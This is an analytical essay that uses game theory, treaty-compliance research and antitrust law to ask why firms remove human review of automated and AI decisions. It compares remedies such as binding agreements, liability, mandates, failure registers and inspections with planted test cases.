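An agreement to keep human review should appeal to firms that remove it only because they fear their rivals, but not to firms that would remove it anyway, so the right remedy depends on why firms remove review.

| Situation | Who would sign an agreement to keep review | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Everyone, but each would then gain by breaking it | A binding agreement with inspections and penalties |
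| Assurance game | Everyone, and each would keep to it if it trusted the others | Reliable information about what others do, and pledges conditional on theirs |
| Preference | Nobody | A mandate, liability or a tax that lowers b |
| Learning from rivals' apparent success | Firms that still doubt the technology | Evidence about failures |
| Removal raises every rival's profit | Nobody | Competition enforcement |

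Most of the 2025 and 2026 proposals for coordination are about how fast companies develop AI, and the research on treaties is about weapons, tariffs and pollution. Neither measures the removal of human review, so both apply to it only by analogy.

### When firms would rather keep review

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, b is −2 and both G and L are 5. Every firm would sign an agreement to keep review, but each could then gain 3 by breaking it while the others obeyed. To deter this, the expected penalty must exceed 3. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed 12.

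In the assurance game, a firm keeps human review as long as it expects fewer than a quarter of its rivals to remove theirs. It needs a reason to believe that the others are keeping review, but it doesn't need the threat of a fine. An auditor could publish how many firms still have reviewers, or each firm could pledge to keep review if enough of the others do. Such pledges can fail if every firm waits for another to go first, so they need a common starting date.

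The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts AI companies in the first group, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on even if its rivals verifiably slowed down or paused. Anthropic's own words fit the second group better. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

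Penalties can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Suppose a firm expects to pay a penalty of 4 if it breaks the agreement while the others keep it. Its gain from doing so falls from +3 to −1. If the agreement has collapsed and nobody pays penalties any more, it still gains 3 by removing review. These are the same gains as in the assurance game, so each firm will now keep the agreement if it trusts the others to.

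In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks the companies kept going because none could be confident that the others would follow if it paused. But companies that didn't want to pause would have behaved the same way.

### When firms want to remove it

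If firms prefer to remove review, someone outside the industry has to change b before they will agree to keep it. Take the firm from the earlier table, with b = +2 and G and L both 5, and suppose that removing review also causes 6 units of harm to outsiders. If a court makes the firm pay for half of that harm, b falls to −1. The firm still gains −1 + 5 = +4 by removing review, so liability alone doesn't stop it. But it would now rather that everyone kept review, so it would be willing to join an agreement. Without an agreement, the court would have to charge the firm more than 7 to make it keep review, which is more than the 6 units of harm it causes.

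Fines work less well on public agencies, because they mostly move money from one public account to another. An agency like the one behind Robodebt is more likely to respond to a law that invalidates unreviewed decisions, because it couldn't collect debts based on them.

Amodei has proposed a mandate that would let the government block the training or release of a model. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls stopping development undesirable, so a permanent halt would probably have to come from a law like theirs rather than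 an agreement Anthropic would sign.

Learning calls for a different remedy because the firm may be mistaken about b. Suppose that removing review saves a firm 3 a year, and that each year one firm in twenty makes an error that costs it 80. The average loss is 4, so b is −1. A firm that watches six competitors for a year has about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of seeing no error, and may then conclude that removing review is worth 3. An industry of 200 such firms would make about ten errors a year, so a shared register of failures would correct the mistake. If firms learned from the register that errors were rarer than they had feared, more of them would drop review.

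Firms would welcome an agreement to remove human review if removing it raised every rival's profit, as pricing software seems to have done at pairs of German petrol stations. Competition enforcement fits this case but has a gap. Two American appeals courts have made liability depend on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Software that only reads a rival's posted prices would escape liability under that test, even if it had learned not to undercut them. European enforcers don't have to prove a formal agreement, but they must show a concerted practice or an exchange of information. Two systems that learned separately to keep prices high may involve neither. A regulator might get further by making stations wait before they can match a price cut.

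### One firm that will not sign

An industry may contain both kinds of firm. Suppose five firms compete. Four have b = −2, G = 1 and L = 9, and the fifth has the same G and L but b = +2. Each firm's gain from removing review is b + (1 − p)G + pL, where p is the share of its four rivals that have removed it.

If everyone else keeps review, each of the four would gain −2 + 1 = −1 by removing it, so they keep it. The fifth would gain 2 + 1 = 3, so it removes review. That raises p to 0.25 for the other four, and their gain from removing review becomes −2 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = +1, so they remove it too.

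| Outcome | Each of the four | The fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All five keep review | 0 | 0 |
| Only the fifth removes it | −2.25 | +3 |
| All five remove it | −2 | +2 |

If only the four agreed to keep review, each would lose 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to the fifth, which is more than the 2 it loses when everyone removes review. They therefore won't sign without the fifth. The fifth does best when the other four keep their reviewers, so it might well praise an agreement it doesn't intend to join.

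This result depends on the size of L and the number of firms. If L were 7, the four would lose only 1.75 each and would sign without the fifth, but they'd need penalties because each could still gain 0.5 by leaving. With 20 rivals instead of four, a single defector makes p 0.05, and the gain from following it is −2 + 0.95 + 0.45 = −0.6, so nobody follows. The leading AI developers are few enough to resemble the five-firm case. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

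The four could pay the fifth to keep review. The fifth gets 2 if everyone removes review, so it should accept a binding contract that pays it 2.4. That is 0.6 from each of the four, who would each lose 2 without the contract. But a competition authority may object to firms paying a rival to hold back.

A law avoids this problem, and the penalty can be smaller if the law comes early. While all five keep review, a penalty just above 3 deters the fifth from removing it, and the others never have to pay. Once all five have removed review, any of the four that restored it alone would lose −2 + 9 = 7. The penalty must then exceed 7 to get them to restore review one at a time, unless the law makes everyone restore it on the same day.

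### What high compliance can hide

Governments mostly obey the treaties they sign, even when nobody punishes violations. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warn against concluding from this that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She is delighted that its orchestras make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that made no cuts, but she hasn't considered that her orchestras may now be playing easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and tend to avoid those they would be tempted to break.

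They therefore measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some well-known treaties required little change. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging gases before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required such cuts.

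Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because they increase the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. World trade followed the same pattern, with countries making violations easier to punish as they agreed to remove more barriers. Retaliation became almost automatic under the World Trade Organization.

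Downs and colleagues call the scholars on the other side the managerial school. They include Abram and Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell, who think most violations come from unclear terms, a lack of means or unexpected changes, and that clearer rules, practical help and openness work better than punishment. For example, a hospital that supports a rule on human review might break it because it can't find enough trained reviewers. A fine would leave it with less money to train them. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, places such work among newer approaches that take international law and institutions seriously, after decades dominated by theories centred on state power.

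The two sides disagree partly about which game describes the situation states are in. In an assurance game, a useful agreement would have high compliance without penalties, because each side would only need to know what the other would do. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists assume. They also acknowledge that some deep arms agreements had little enforcement. One was START, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40%, though they point out that the Soviet system that had built the weapons then disappeared.

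The depth of an agreement on human review would be the number of decisions that people check only because of the agreement. If every lender already reviews 60% of its loan refusals, an agreement to review at least half would have perfect compliance and zero depth. The White House accord may also have little depth, since some of the companies that signed it may already have had the internal controls it covers.

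Proposals between states are still too general to judge. A Finnish-led declaration calls for AI to remain under human control, but Britain had not signed it by late September (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Two months later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on the same principle for the G20 group of large economies. One of the compact's four aims is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Almost any government could claim to meet that aim today. How much the compact requires will depend on the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish.

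### Competition law and agreements between rivals

American law bans some agreements between competitors, however good the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause in developing AI looks much like one. An agreement to keep human reviewers is less obviously illegal, because each firm can still sell as much as it likes. But it commits competitors to an expense that each might otherwise cut, and customers could argue that it keeps prices up.

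Safety may not be a defence if an agreement between companies to keep human review is challenged under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead writes that a court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

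The agreement that would best solve a prisoner's dilemma also carries the most legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers hear about it and pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that the others will pause. A formal agreement with notification, verification and consequences for defection would work better, but these features would also prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

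Even public statements of support carry some legal risk. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually. Their evidence includes a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement comes close to answering the joint-outcome question, so lawyers may now advise executives not to answer it.

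AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is suspicious of the request because regulation combined with an exemption could protect large companies from new competitors. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

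Other remedies are legally easier. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that guidance from 2014 gives companies some assurance that they may share technical information on cyber threats, though it doesn't settle whether they may agree on pace or release dates. A register of AI failures could follow the same model. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that companies can also admit outside evaluators without coordinating with anyone. Felstead argues that if a statute requires every developer to stop at a certain point, obeying it is plainly not a conspiracy. Governments could carry out an international agreement through such statutes.

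### Checking that review is real

An agreement to keep human review is worth little if firms can satisfy it with a signature. The obvious statistic, how often reviewers overrule the software, can't show whether they are paying attention. If reviewers never overrule a correct decision, then

share overruled = share of decisions that are wrong × share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch

Reviewers overrule 2% of decisions whether the software is wrong 2% of the time and they catch every error, or it is wrong 20% of the time and they catch one error in ten.

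An inspector could tell whether reviewers read the files or just sign them by adding fictitious cases with deliberate errors. A reviewer who catches 80 out of 100 is evidently reading the files, while one who catches two is probably just signing. The inspector would have to make the cases realistic and choose them without the firm's help, since managers could otherwise warn their staff. Checking time records is easier and can expose the worst cases, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial, but a file that stays open for ten minutes hasn't necessarily been read. The inspector should also check what happens to reviewers who often disagree with the software, because catching errors doesn't help if reviewers are afraid to report them.

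Checking that a company keeps human review requires close access. Amodei compares his proposed evaluators to the supervisors whom American regulators place inside large banks, according to Holland & Knight. The evaluators could watch reviewers at work, but they might come to depend on the company's goodwill.

Even diligent reviewers may miss errors made by the most advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inspectors who plant errors to test reviewers can't plant ones they don't know how to recognise themselves.

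The problem is harder still between armed forces. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army could restore human approval for an inspection and switch it off the next day. Even physical limits have been hard to police. Downs and colleagues recount that Japan systematically built ships heavier than it declared under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, and that the United States failed to detect most of these violations. American officials knew of or suspected some of them, but domestic politics kept the government from responding effectively.

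### The cost of choosing the wrong remedy

If a government thinks rivals are forcing firms to remove human review when the firms prefer to remove it, it will spend its time negotiating an agreement that nobody wants to keep. Firms may sign anyway and take credit for it while the harm to outsiders continues. If the government also exempts the firms from competition law, they will have a legal reason to meet, and they could use those meetings to coordinate on other things.

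The opposite mistake leads a regulator to fine firms that would have cooperated. Suppose the regulator believes b is +2 and sets a fine of 2.5, but the firms are in the prisoner's dilemma with b = −2. Each firm still gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 by removing review, so they all remove it, pay the fine and end at −4.5. They would have supported a binding rule and perhaps reported rivals that broke it.

Relying on pledges in a prisoner's dilemma hurts a firm that keeps its word when its rival doesn't. In the earlier example, that firm gets −5, compared with −2 if it had also broken its promise, and it's unlikely to trust the next agreement. Building a full inspection system for an assurance game is a less serious mistake, because the agreement will still hold. But it wastes money, takes longer and may expose the firms to lawsuits that a public register would have avoided.

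Publicizing AI failures won't help if firms already know the risks and remove human review because they fear their rivals. If firms remove it only because they have misjudged the technology, a permanent rule may force them to keep reviewers long after the software is good enough to work without them.

A mandate with real penalties can work whether organizations remove human review because rivals force them to or because they prefer to, so it is attractive when the diagnosis is uncertain and mistakes could do great harm. In either case, though, it can be harder on small companies than on large ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposals but the makers of many small custom models can't, according to Ya Libnan. A small lender would have the same difficulty with a rule that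 required a trained reviewer on every shift, and the rule could leave larger lenders with fewer competitors.
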